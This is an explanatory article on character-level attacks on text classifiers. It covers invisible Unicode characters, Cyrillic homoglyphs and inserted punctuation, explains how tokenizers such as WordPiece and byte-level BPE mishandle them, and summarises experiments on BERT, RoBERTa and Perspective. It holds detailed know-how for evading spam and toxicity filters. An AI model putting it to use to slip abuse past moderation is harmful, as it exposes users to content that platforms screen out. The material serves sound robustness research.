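# Character-level attacks on text classifiers: invisible characters, lookalike letters and inserted punctuation

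## How text is encoded and how classifiers read it

A character-level attack changes the characters of a message but not its wording, so that people can still read it but a text classifier's output changes. Text classifiers sort text into categories such as spam, toxic or harmless, and platforms use them to decide which messages to deliver, hide or pass to a human moderator. The changes are small, such as an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin one it resembles, or a full stop in the middle of a word. Some authors call these attacks "syntactic", referring to the surface form of the text rather than its grammar.

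The attacks work because computers store text as numbers, whereas people read the shapes that a screen draws from those numbers. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a Google search for "The meaning of life", which returned about 990 million results at the time. The same phrase with 250 invisible characters added looked identical but returned none.

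### Code points, glyphs and fonts

Nearly all modern software stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called its code point. The usual notation is "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal, so the Latin letter a is U+0061. The standard's *General Structure* chapter defines a range of 1,114,112 code points. According to the Unicode Consortium's announcement of version 18.0 (2026), characters now occupy 172,808 of them.

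Unicode assigns each character a number, and a font supplies the shape on the screen, called a glyph. One character can have several glyphs. The italic form of Cyrillic п, for example, customarily looks different in Russia and Serbia. Few fonts for modern languages include the ancient Linear B script, and most software shows a placeholder, such as an empty box, when a glyph is missing. An obscure character is therefore usually visible even if the font lacks it. A true invisible character is a valid character designed to display nothing.

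Invisible characters exist because some writing systems need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that Thai and Khmer put no visible spaces between words, so a writer can insert a zero-width space (U+200B) to mark where a line may break. In Persian, letters within a word normally join, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two adjacent letters from joining, which can change the meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "names of" without the non-joiner and "a letter" with it. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a related character, the zero-width joiner (U+200D), to display correctly. Deleting every invisible character from incoming text can therefore change the text's meaning or appearance.

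Pajola and Conti, in *Fall of Giants* (2021), counted 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could use. Other invisible characters include variation selectors, which choose between alternative forms of the character before them. Version 18.0 of Unicode recommends that software make irregular uses of variation selectors visible, because researchers have shown that invisible sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

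Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points. In most fonts, a reader cannot tell Latin o from Cyrillic о or Greek ο. Unicode encodes the three separately because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them. Merging lookalikes would also break routine operations such as converting text to lower case. For example, three capital letters look like a D with a bar through it, but each has a different lower-case form. If the capitals shared one code point, that code point alone would not determine which lower-case letter to use.

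The Consortium publishes lists of such lookalikes, one of which maps about 6,565 characters to their visual equivalents, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Consortium cannot withdraw any of these characters because the standard's stability rules make code point assignments permanent, so any remedy has to be in the software that handles the text.

Lookalike substitution is older than the classifiers. Many typewriters had no keys for 1 and 0, so typists used l and O, and some kept the habit on computers. In July 2000 somebody used the domain paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the l, to collect passwords for paypal.com. This is the earliest case of deception that Boucher and colleagues found. Soon afterwards Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher registered a variant of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters, to show that it could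 be done. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a study of detectors for machine-written text, traces the homoglyph attack to them. In 2018, developers of the SpamAssassin filter discussed how to handle the zero-width characters that spammers were hiding in messages. A fake domain misleads a person, while the computer easily tells the two addresses apart. Attacks on classifiers instead alter a message so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person still reads the intended words.

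### One comment through a moderation pipeline

Suppose a reader posts "What a silly idea" under a news article. The site's software first cleans the text. It may strip web formatting, shorten runs of spaces or convert capitals to lowercase. Some systems also apply normalisation, which converts variant characters to a standard form or removes them.

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. Early systems kept a dictionary of whole words and replaced any other word with a single placeholder, the unknown token. Many newer systems split words into common fragments, so a rare word still reaches the model as several familiar pieces. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and computes a score from them. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, describes how altering a character makes the tokenizer turn the word into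 an unknown token or the wrong fragments.

A score's meaning depends on the moderation service, the commercial interface that scores submitted text. Google's Perspective API returns separate scores for toxicity and for narrower categories such as insult, threat and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion.

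A platform typically acts on a comment when its score exceeds a set value, called a threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, documentation for an older version of its commenting software, gives an example. The software sends each comment to Perspective and compares the score it gets back with a threshold, which is 0.8 unless the site changes it. A comment that scores below the threshold, as "What a silly idea" probably would, appears immediately. If a comment scores above it, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite. If the second version still scores too high, the software withholds it and sends it to a moderator, who sees the score and decides whether to publish it.

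A lower threshold catches more abuse but also holds up more harmless comments, so no threshold suits everyone. *How to select thresholds*, a guide from the vendor Unitary, advises customers to choose according to which kind of mistake they can better tolerate. It also warns that the vendor's scores are distributed differently in each category, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in two categories. Discourse, which makes forum software, found that its toxicity models worked well for brands with zero tolerance but flagged far too much on more lenient forums. It planned to replace them with a language model that each forum could instruct in its own rules, though a language model also has a tokenizer.

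### The alterations

The word "hello" is enough to show the main kinds. In the table, code points appear without the "U+".

| Alteration | On the screen | Stored code points |
|---|---|---|
| None | hello | 0068 0065 006C 006C 006F |
| Invisible character (zero-width space) | hello | 0068 0065 006C **200B** 006C 006F |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic о for Latin o) | hellо | 0068 0065 006C 006C **043E** |
| Punctuation insertion | h.e.l.l.o | 0068 **002E** 0065 **002E** 006C **002E** 006C **002E** 006F |
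| Spacing insertion | hel lo | 0068 0065 006C **0020** 006C 006F |

Adding an invisible character makes the stored word longer without changing how it looks. Swapping a letter for a homoglyph keeps the length the same but changes one of the stored numbers. Punctuation and spaces inserted inside a word are visible, so they rely on the reader to skip over them. Digit-for-letter spelling, as in "he11o", similarly relies on the reader to see the digits as letters.

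Boucher and colleagues describe two further kinds, which use control characters. Reordering controls exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear on the same line as English, but an attacker can use them to store letters in one order and display them in another. Deletion controls such as the backspace (U+0008) remove a neighbouring character from the display while leaving it in storage. Deletions are awkward to use because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the raw codes directly. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies Boucher and colleagues' scheme to program code that people submit to GPT models.

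### What the sender wants and can see

The sender wants to alter a message that would score above the threshold so that it scores below it but still has the intended effect on the reader. An altered insult, for example, must still insult its target. In experiments, the true label, which is the one a human reader would give, must stay the same after the alteration. If s(x) is the score of the original text x, x′ is the altered text and t is the threshold, the attack succeeds when s(x) ≥ t and s(x′) < t, and people would still put x and x′ in the same category.

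Researchers differ on how noticeable they allow an alteration to be. Boucher and colleagues accept one only if standard software displays the text exactly as before, or if the average reader of a common font would miss the difference. Invisible characters and good homoglyphs meet this standard. "H.e.l.l.o" does not, but anyone can still read it, which is often enough for evading a filter.

For the attack to work in practice, the message also has to arrive intact, and phones and networks could in principle drop or replace unusual characters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for text messages and found that both invisible characters and homoglyphs survived delivery over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

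Senders rarely know the model's internals, so researchers imitate their position with a black-box test, in which the tester submits text and sees only the output. Boucher and colleagues allowed themselves unlimited submissions, but an ordinary user of a platform may learn only whether a post appeared, and too many attempts may draw attention. Some designs reveal more. The Coral warning is meant to encourage politeness, but senders also learn from it that a comment scored above the threshold, and they are then invited to try again.

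Some attacks change the wording instead of the characters. A synonym attack replaces words with near-equivalents, and a paraphrase attack rewrites the sentence. Both exploit what a model has failed to learn about language, and the attacker needs some way to check that the meaning has survived. Often the meaning shifts slightly, or the result reads oddly enough for people to notice. Changing characters avoids most of that work. Eger and colleagues point out in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) that swapping letters for lookalikes takes no linguistic knowledge beyond the characters themselves, so the same method carries over to other languages and tasks. Ordinary typing errors fall between the two types because they change characters but leave a visible misspelling and sometimes produce a different word.

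### How researchers measure the damage

The simplest measure is accuracy on altered text, the share of altered messages that a classifier still labels correctly. It means little without the accuracy on the same messages before alteration, because a classifier that started at 70% has less accuracy to lose than one that started at 95%.

In moderation, the more serious mistake is letting a toxic message through. The error finding rate measures only this mistake, as the share of altered toxic texts that a system passes as harmless. If a tester submits 200 altered toxic comments and the system passes 90, the rate is 45%. The system may have passed some of those 90 even without the alteration, so the rate can overstate the alteration's effect unless the tester first removes the texts that the system already missed.

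Both figures depend on the perturbation budget, the number of character changes an attack may make in one text. Boucher and colleagues tested budgets from zero to five and counted each invisible character, homoglyph or reordering as one change, although a reordering inserts ten characters. *Fact-Saboteurs* caps the total number of changes in a text. *Stumbling Blocks* allows at most one edit per word, so the allowance grows with the length of the text. Five changes affect a much larger share of a ten-word text message than of a long forum post, so two studies that report the same budget may have altered their texts to quite different degrees.

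Tests of commercial services can also report the change in score, s(x) − s(x′), but this is easy to misread because the size of the drop does not show whether the site's decision changed. For example, a hypothetical site holds comments that score 0.8 or higher. If an alteration lowers one comment's score from 0.97 to 0.85, the site still holds it. A smaller drop, from 0.82 to 0.78, gets a second comment published. A third comment has the largest drop, from 0.60 to 0.20, but the site would have published it anyway. If the threshold were 0.9, the alteration would get the first comment published, and the second would have been published without any alteration.

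Some drops in score are large enough to get a message past almost any threshold a platform might choose. In one example from Boucher and colleagues, deletion controls lowered an insulting sentence's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. For smaller drops, an outside tester can't work out how many messages would get through, because the service returns a score but each customer sets its own threshold.

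## What altered characters do inside a classifier

How far a score falls depends on what is left of the altered word when the model computes the score. Sometimes the software removes the added character first, so the score doesn't change. Sometimes the whole word becomes an unknown token, and the model can't use what it learned about that word. In other systems, the word splits into fragments that seldom appeared in the training data and so carry little information or the wrong information.

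The steps before the model mostly determine which of these happens. Most earlier attacks exploited weaknesses in what a model had learned. The attack in *Fall of Giants* instead targets the step that turns tokens into numbers, which Pajola and Conti call indexing. The attacker can therefore break a word without knowing anything about the model that follows.

### A toy spam score

A very simple spam filter shows how much each outcome matters. The filter gives every token a weight, adds the weights to a starting value (the bias) and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

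score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the bias is −2, "lottery" has a weight of +4, and the other words in the message have a weight of 0.

| What reaches the model | Total (z) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "lottery", intact | −2 + 4 = 2 | 0.88 |
| An unknown token with weight 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Fragments worth +1.5 together | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

Both altered messages get through at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.3 the filter still catches the one with fragments, because the fragments keep part of the word's weight.

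The numbers are invented, and the attack would be less effective in two cases. If the message also contained a word worth +3, the intact score would be 0.99, and turning "lottery" into an unknown token would lower it only to 0.73, so the sender would have to alter the other word too. A filter trained on a lot of disguised spam could also learn that unknown tokens are a sign of spam. If it gave them a weight of +3, the message in the table would score 0.73 with "lottery" unknown. In neural networks, the effect of losing a word also depends on the rest of the sentence, because they do not simply add up weights like this.

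### Keyword lists and word vocabularies

A keyword list is the easiest filter to defeat. The software compares the stored characters of each word with those of the listed words, so any difference prevents a match, whether the sender adds a zero-width space to "lottery", replaces the o with a Cyrillic о, or puts a full stop or a space after "lot".

Adding the altered spellings to the list does not work for long. "Lottery" has six gaps between its letters, so inserting just one of the 24 zero-width characters that Pajola and Conti counted gives 144 variants. If each gap can hold one of the 24 or nothing, there are 25⁶ possibilities, or about 244 million, and they all look the same on the screen.

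Pajola and Conti tested zero-width characters on VaderSentiment, a free program that looks up words in a list and scores how positive or negative they are. They took 1,094 hateful tweets that each contained at least one word the program scored as negative, and inserted the characters into those words. One character per word was enough to lower the median negativity score from 0.35 to 0.0. The result was almost guaranteed, though, because they used VaderSentiment itself to choose which words to alter.

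Classifiers with a word vocabulary learn from examples, but like a word list, they still need an exact match to recognise a word. Pajola and Conti describe two possible results when "I hate this album" has zero-width characters inside "hate". A system that replaces unrecognised words with an unknown token gets "I", unknown, "this", "album". A system that discards unrecognised words gets "I", "this", "album", which is neutral. If the sender alters every word, the second system may have nothing left to classify.

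A homoglyph has the same effect, since a word with one Cyrillic letter is not in an English vocabulary either. Inserted punctuation and spaces can work differently. Many word tokenizers split text at punctuation and all of them split it at spaces, so "lot.tery" and "lot tery" both become "lot" and "tery". "Tery" is probably unknown, but "lot" is an ordinary word with its own weight, which the model uses instead of the weight for "lottery".

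### Subword tokenizers

Subword tokenizers can build a rare word from fragments, so they produce far fewer unknown tokens. They usually split an altered word into fragments instead of replacing it with an unknown token.

WordPiece is the method used in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many classifiers build on. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then the longest entry that continues from there, and repeats until the word ends. If nothing matches at any point, the entire word becomes an unknown token. When "lottery" contains a Cyrillic о, the word splits around that letter if the vocabulary has a mid-word entry for it. Otherwise, the whole word becomes an unknown token.

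A tokenizer can lose a whole word because one letter is missing from its vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared how 14 tokenizers handle errors and variations in ordinary text. In one example, the tokenizer of multilingual BERT (mBERT) turned the Turkish word "ineğin", a form of the word for cow, into a single unknown token. It split the misspelling "inekin", with k in place of ğ, into two pieces, so the misspelling preserved more information than the correct spelling.

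Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, the documentation of an open-source language toolkit that reproduces BERT's steps, explains that BERT splits text at every punctuation mark and makes the mark a separate token. This happens before WordPiece runs, so "Lot.tery" becomes "lot", a full stop and one or more pieces for "tery", and WordPiece cannot match it to "lottery".

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It then applies the same merges to split new text. A character inserted into "lottery" separates letters that would have merged, and a Cyrillic о rarely merges with the Latin letters around it because Cyrillic and Latin letters seldom occurred side by side in the training text.

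Altıntaş and colleagues show that an ordinary typing error can split a word into several tokens. The tokenizers of mBERT, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 all have "doctor" as a single token, but mBERT's splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro", GPT-4o's into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's into "do", "ct" and "ro". The researchers also point out that many tokenizers have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front. Changing "hello" to "hel lo" therefore splits the word and also gives "lo" the form of a new word.

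Some of the resulting pieces are a poor basis for a score. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines BPE tokens that were useful as intermediate steps while the vocabulary was being built but that almost always merge into longer tokens in normal text. The model hardly ever receives such a token during training, so it learns little about it. An unusual spelling can block the last merge and leave the token in the model's input. In the study, removing these tokens from the vocabulary helped models handle noisy and misspelled text.

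Many current language models use a byte-level version of BPE, which starts from bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a zero-width space three. There are only 256 possible bytes, and a tokenizer with an entry for each can represent any input without an unknown token, as *Normalizers*, part of Hugging Face's tokenizer documentation, explains.

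Such a tokenizer therefore treats a zero-width space as ordinary input. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages adapted from o200k_base, the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. An input with 50 zero-width spaces produced no unknown tokens, and the vocabulary contains 18 tokens that include invisible or text-direction characters, inherited from o200k_base's noisy web data. The invisible character does damage by separating letters that would usually form a token together, much as a full stop would.

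Some byte-pair tokenizers lack some of the 256 possible bytes. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, includes three trained only on English text that lack 32 bytes because those bytes never occurred in the training sample. These tokenizers delete the missing bytes without warning. Deleting all the bytes of an invisible character would restore the original word, but deleting those of a Cyrillic о would turn "lottery" into "lttery", which still splits into the wrong pieces.

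### Character and byte models

Some classifiers work on single characters or bytes instead of words and word fragments. An alteration then changes only one element of the sequence, so the model still receives most of "lottery". Google moved its Perspective service to this design. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual model that works on bytes and needs no separate tokenizer. The model did better than strong comparison models in tests that included disguised but readable text.

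Character models can still have a limited vocabulary. Pajola and Conti distinguish models that replace an unrecognised character with an unknown token from those that discard it. If "hate" has a zero-width character in each gap, a model that replaces unrecognised characters receives h, unknown, a, unknown, t, unknown, e, so each insertion adds noise. A model that discards them receives h, a, t, e, the same input as the unaltered word.

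Discarding unrecognised characters is much less useful against the other alterations. It removes a Cyrillic о but doesn't restore the Latin o it replaced. It leaves inserted full stops and spaces in place, because any character model trained on ordinary text recognises them.

### Which tokenizers remove invisible characters

Whether a zero-width character affects a classifier often depends on a cleaning step that runs before the tokenizer splits the text. BERT's cleaning step, which is on by default according to Hugging Face's documentation, deletes it. The source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* shows that this step removes control characters and format characters, the Unicode category that includes the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner. If "lottery" contains a zero-width space, this step restores the word before WordPiece runs.

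This cleaning stops zero-width characters from producing the unknown tokens and wrong fragments that *Fact-Saboteurs* describes, but homoglyphs can still produce them because the code contains no table of lookalikes.

BERT's cleaning also leaves some invisible tricks partly intact:

- The cleaning deletes a backspace but keeps the extra letter that the backspace was hiding.
- It deletes reordering controls but leaves the letters in the wrong order.
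- Unicode classifies variation selectors as combining marks, like accents, and not as format characters. Versions of BERT that convert text to lower case also strip accents by default, which removes variation selectors. Versions that keep capital letters do not.

SentencePiece, another common tokenizer program, treats invisible characters differently. According to its *Use custom normalization rule*, it applies by default a variant of the Unicode normalisation form NFKC with extra handling of spaces. NFKC replaces special forms of a character with the ordinary one, so a single character for the joined letters "fi" becomes f and i, but it does not turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones.

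The extra handling of spaces matters more for invisible characters, because it can split words. Hugging Face offers a cleaner called Nmt, which it describes as equivalent to SentencePiece's original preprocessing for translation. According to the code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*, Nmt turns zero-width spaces, joiners and non-joiners into ordinary spaces. "Lottery" with a zero-width space in the middle therefore becomes "lot tery", just as if the sender had used a visible space.

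That choice has some basis, because the Unicode Consortium lists word breaking among the processes that layout controls are meant to influence. It suits Thai but not Persian, and it doesn't stop the attack in English, so no single rule is right for every language.

Developers can replace SentencePiece's default normalisation rule with another, including one called "identity" that changes nothing. An operator can check which rule a particular model uses in the model file. In the survey of 14 tokenizers by Altıntaş and colleagues, only those of mBERT and XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, normalised or removed zero-width characters. Eleven, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, kept them as tokens, and one kept them as three bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* treats sanitising such characters as the job of the application around the tokenizer. If the application's developers assume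 that the tokenizer does this, the characters reach the model unsanitised.

The table shows what should happen to "lottery" with one alteration in the middle and no other protection.

| System | Zero-width space | Cyrillic о | Full stop or space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | No match | No match | No match |
| Word vocabulary | Usually unknown or discarded | Unknown or discarded | Splits into other words, some unknown |
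| WordPiece with BERT's cleaning | Word intact | Splits or becomes unknown | Splits |
| SentencePiece with its default rule | Splits at a space | Splits, perhaps with an unknown piece | Splits |
| Byte-level BPE without cleaning | Splits | Splits | Splits |
| Character model that discards unknown characters | Word intact | One letter missing | One extra character |

Altıntaş and colleagues also measured the effect of the tokenizer alone. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design and sources of training text but different tokenizers, and tested them on easy multiple-choice questions. The tokenizer does the same job in these models as in classifiers. The models lost an average of 11% of their original accuracy when the English questions contained homoglyphs. The loss ranged from 3% for two of the models to 28% for the one using the tokenizer from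 Aya, a multilingual model.

Zero-width characters had almost no average effect in Chinese but caused a 24% loss in Persian. The model with mBERT's tokenizer had the smallest loss in Persian, 9%, which is consistent with the tokenizer removing the characters when it cleans the text. Removing them all should have prevented any loss, so some alterations probably did more than add a character, for example by using a zero-width character in place of a space. The loss with XGLM's tokenizer was 19%, no better than with some tokenizers that keep the characters. XGLM's tokenizer may turn them into spaces, as SentencePiece does by default. The benchmark has only 40 basic questions per language, though, so one or two answers can account for the smaller differences.

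### A controlled test on six sentiment models

Altıntaş and colleagues varied the tokenizer in their comparison but did not test classifiers. Pajola and Conti had already tested the predictions on classifiers in 2021, before they turned to commercial services. They trained six models to label tweets as positive or negative, using Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets, half positive and half negative.

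Two of the models were linear classifiers, much like the toy spam filter. One used sequences of one to three words, and the other used sequences of one to five characters. The other four were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry information forward. Two of these took words as tokens, from a vocabulary of 25,000, and two took characters, from a vocabulary of 100. In each pair, one network had an unknown token and the other discarded whatever it did not recognise.

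Pajola and Conti tested the attack on negative tweets that they had kept out of training. They used VaderSentiment to find the negative words and dropped tweets that had none, which left about 75,000. They then made two altered copies of each tweet, one with a single zero-width character in the middle of every negative word and the other with a zero-width character between all the letters of those words. The table shows the share of negative tweets that each model classified as positive.

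| Model | Unrecognised items | Accuracy before the attack | Original | One character per word | One in every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, character sequences | Discarded | 77.2% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Linear, word sequences | Discarded | 73.2% | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Recurrent, characters | Discarded | 81.5% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Recurrent, characters | Unknown token | 82.4% | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
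| Recurrent, words | Discarded | 84.3% | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Recurrent, words | Unknown token | 84.4% | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

The two word-based networks behaved as the theory predicts. Under attack, the one that discards unknown words classed 37.8% of negative tweets as positive, up from 6.9%, an increase of about 23,000 tweets. Adding more characters to a word did no further harm, because the word already failed to match the vocabulary. Both networks were the most accurate on unaltered tweets and the most affected by the attack, so accuracy on unaltered text would have been a poor guide to which model to deploy.

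Among the character-based networks, the one with an unknown token did worse as the number of insertions grew, which fits the idea that each insertion adds noise. The network that discards unknown characters was unharmed, and its error rate was identical for both altered copies, as expected if discarding turns them back into the same text.

The attack should also have left that network's error rate unchanged, but the rate fell from 5.3% on the original tweets to 3.7%. Pajola and Conti don't explain the improvement. Their procedure split each tweet into words and rejoined them, which may have changed the spacing or punctuation slightly. Whatever the reason, differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table may have nothing to do with invisible characters. The rise of about 31 points for the word-based networks is far too large to explain that way.

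The linear models show that discarding unknown items does not by itself protect a classifier. The character-sequence model discards any sequence it does not recognise, yet its errors more than doubled. It forms its sequences before discarding any, so a zero-width character in the middle of "hate" breaks up that sequence and leaves only shorter ones. The recurrent network avoided this problem because it discarded the invisible characters themselves and kept every letter.

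The linear word model's results are harder to explain. More insertions did more damage, although one should have done all of it, as in the word-based networks. A possible reason is that scikit-learn, the software library behind this model, by default splits words at characters such as the zero-width space and ignores single letters. One insertion would then leave fragments such as "ha" and "te", while an insertion between every two letters would leave nothing.

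Pajola and Conti conclude that models with unknown tokens are generally more vulnerable. Their results support this for the character-based networks, but the two word-based networks did about equally badly. Those two did badly because they lost the altered word, whether or not a placeholder replaced it.

In every case, the models still classed more than 60% of the altered tweets as negative. The attack altered only words that VaderSentiment lists as negative, and a tweet's tone often depends on other words or on how the words combine. The experiment also tested only zero-width characters, on models that are simple by current standards, so it does not show how well homoglyphs or visible insertions would have worked.

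### What tests on other systems should find

If this account is right, the same altered message should affect different systems very differently. A zero-width space should have no effect on a BERT classifier with standard cleaning but a large effect on a classifier with a word vocabulary. Homoglyphs should work on more systems, since neither BERT's cleaning nor NFKC replaces a Cyrillic letter with its Latin lookalike. Success against one classifier should therefore be weak evidence about another. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* cites earlier research in which how a model splits text had more influence than its architecture or size on whether a message that fooled one model also fooled another.

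A larger model is probably not much safer if the tokenizer stays the same. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and tested them on the full range of errors and variations in their study. The two smaller models each lost 26% of their accuracy, and the largest lost 22%.

Cleaning that removes invisible characters should leave visible insertions in place. A program can delete every zero-width character from an English message without changing what anyone sees, but it cannot delete every space, or the full stops that prices and web addresses need. A service that does this cleaning should therefore give "hello" the same score with and without a zero-width space, but may still score "h.e.l.l.o" quite differently.

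## Laboratory experiments on open classifiers

Anyone can download and run an open classifier, so researchers can submit the same text as often as they like and change one thing at a time. This makes open models good for testing whether the tokenizer determines which alterations work.

### Early attacks that rank words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). The program needs only a classifier's output to estimate which words matter most to the decision, and it then misspells those words. A 2021 survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, lists DeepWordBug's four edits: swapping two neighbouring characters, and replacing, deleting or inserting one.

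Gao and colleagues tested the program on eight datasets, including spam and sentiment. Accuracy fell by an average of 68% for a word-level recurrent network and 48% for a character-level convolutional network (one that looks for short patterns). One would expect a smaller loss from a character-level model.

*TextBugger* (Li et al., 2018) used similar edits against real-world applications. According to the survey, it can insert a space, delete a character, swap two characters, substitute a lookalike character, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. Because the last option changes the wording, TextBugger's overall success rate does not isolate the effect of changed characters.

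### The search in *Bad Characters*

Most of these edits leave visible mistakes. Boucher and colleagues also used a black-box approach but allowed only changes that a reader would miss: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. They tested each type separately on five open models and three commercial services.

For each sentence, their program had to select which changes to make and where. The three invisible characters available were the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner. A 50-character sentence has 51 places to insert one, which gives 153 options for a single insertion and hundreds of millions for five.

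Trying them all would take too long, so the program uses differential evolution, a method that improves a set of guesses by trial and error. It starts with 32 candidates, each a random set of edits to the same sentence, and records the model's output for each. It then creates new candidates by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if it moves the output at least as far from the original result as the old one did. After ten rounds at most, the program keeps the candidate that had the largest effect.

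This search is "gradient-free", meaning it needs no information about how the model's internal values respond to a change, so it works on any system that returns an output. The settings imply that the search tries about 350 versions of each sentence, 32 at the start and 32 more in each round. Boucher and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because a longer search would probably find more effective edits.

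The toxicity test used 250 sentences labelled toxic in a collection of Wikipedia comments to attack IBM's open Toxic Content Classifier. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect.

The results for the other open classifiers are split in a similar way. In these tests, the program tried to make each model give a particular wrong answer. BERT labels names of people, places and organisations. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, identifies emotions. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text, judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

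| Model | Task | Strongest result | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's classifier | Toxicity | Performance down by up to 75% | No effect |
| BERT | Names | Up to 90.2% of attacks succeeded | No effect |
| DistilBERT | Emotion | Up to 79.2% succeeded | No effect |
| RoBERTa | Relation between sentences | Up to 80.0% succeeded | Effective |

About a third of the attacks on RoBERTa would have counted as successes without any change to the text, because the model assigns one of three labels and the program targeted each label in turn.

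### Why invisible characters failed on some models

Boucher and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of effect. The models may have learned to handle invisible characters that appeared in their training data, or their tokenizers may have ignored the characters. The researchers think the tokenizer explanation is more likely for IBM's classifier.

BERT and DistilBERT share a tokenizer whose standard cleaning deletes all three characters in the test, so the models receive the same input as they would without them and their decisions can't change. A model that had only learned to cope with invisible characters would probably still change a few decisions. RoBERTa uses byte-level BPE, which keeps the characters. In one example, five zero-width spaces lowered RoBERTa's score for a contradiction from 99.8% to 0.3%.

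The same cleaning does not undo homoglyphs, reorderings or deletions, which is consistent with the damage those three attacks did. A tester who tried only zero-width characters on IBM's classifier would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

Boucher and colleagues also ran five earlier, visible attacks on RoBERTa, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. When they allowed ten changes, the invisible attacks did about as well as the visible ones.

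### Random edits at three strengths

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argue that people who post spam or abuse are unlikely to use attacks that need unlimited access to a model's predictions. They built a benchmark, Zéroe, from edits that ordinary users might make, such as putting symbols inside words or leaving out vowels. A program made the edits at random, with no feedback from the model.

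They tested a RoBERTa model on a public collection of toxic comments and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.93 on the unaltered comments.

At the low, middle and high levels, the program altered up to 20%, 50% and 80% of the words.

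| Alteration | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Inserted symbols or spaces | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| All letters shuffled | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Vowels removed | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Last letter removed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Keyboard slips | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Real misspellings from Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
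| Words joined together | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Lookalike letters and inserted symbols reduced the model's performance most at the high level, while genuine misspellings had very little effect. Toxic comments online contain many misspellings, so the model had probably learned to recognize them.

The attacks in these rows are not equally severe, though. Removing the last letter changes one character per chosen word at every level. For lookalikes, the level also sets the chance of replacing each letter in a chosen word. The program replaced at most about 4% of all letters at the low level (20% of 20%), compared with 25% at the middle level and 64% at the high level. Its lookalikes also included characters that only resemble the original, such as accented letters, so many would be obvious to a reader. Eger and Benz found that the damage rose roughly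 in line with the number of characters changed, whatever the type of attack.

Part of the damage may come from text being cut off, as well as from misread words. Classifiers such as RoBERTa accept a limited number of tokens and ignore the rest of the text. Lookalikes and inserted symbols split words into more tokens, so the end of a long comment may never reach the model. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, only 5.2% of the unaltered texts exceeded 512 tokens, compared with 87.3% of those with homoglyphs and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces. The study's homoglyph attack was very dense, and a light one would lengthen a text much less. An operator could avoid this part of the loss by splitting long texts and scoring each piece.

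### Meta's tests by type of alteration

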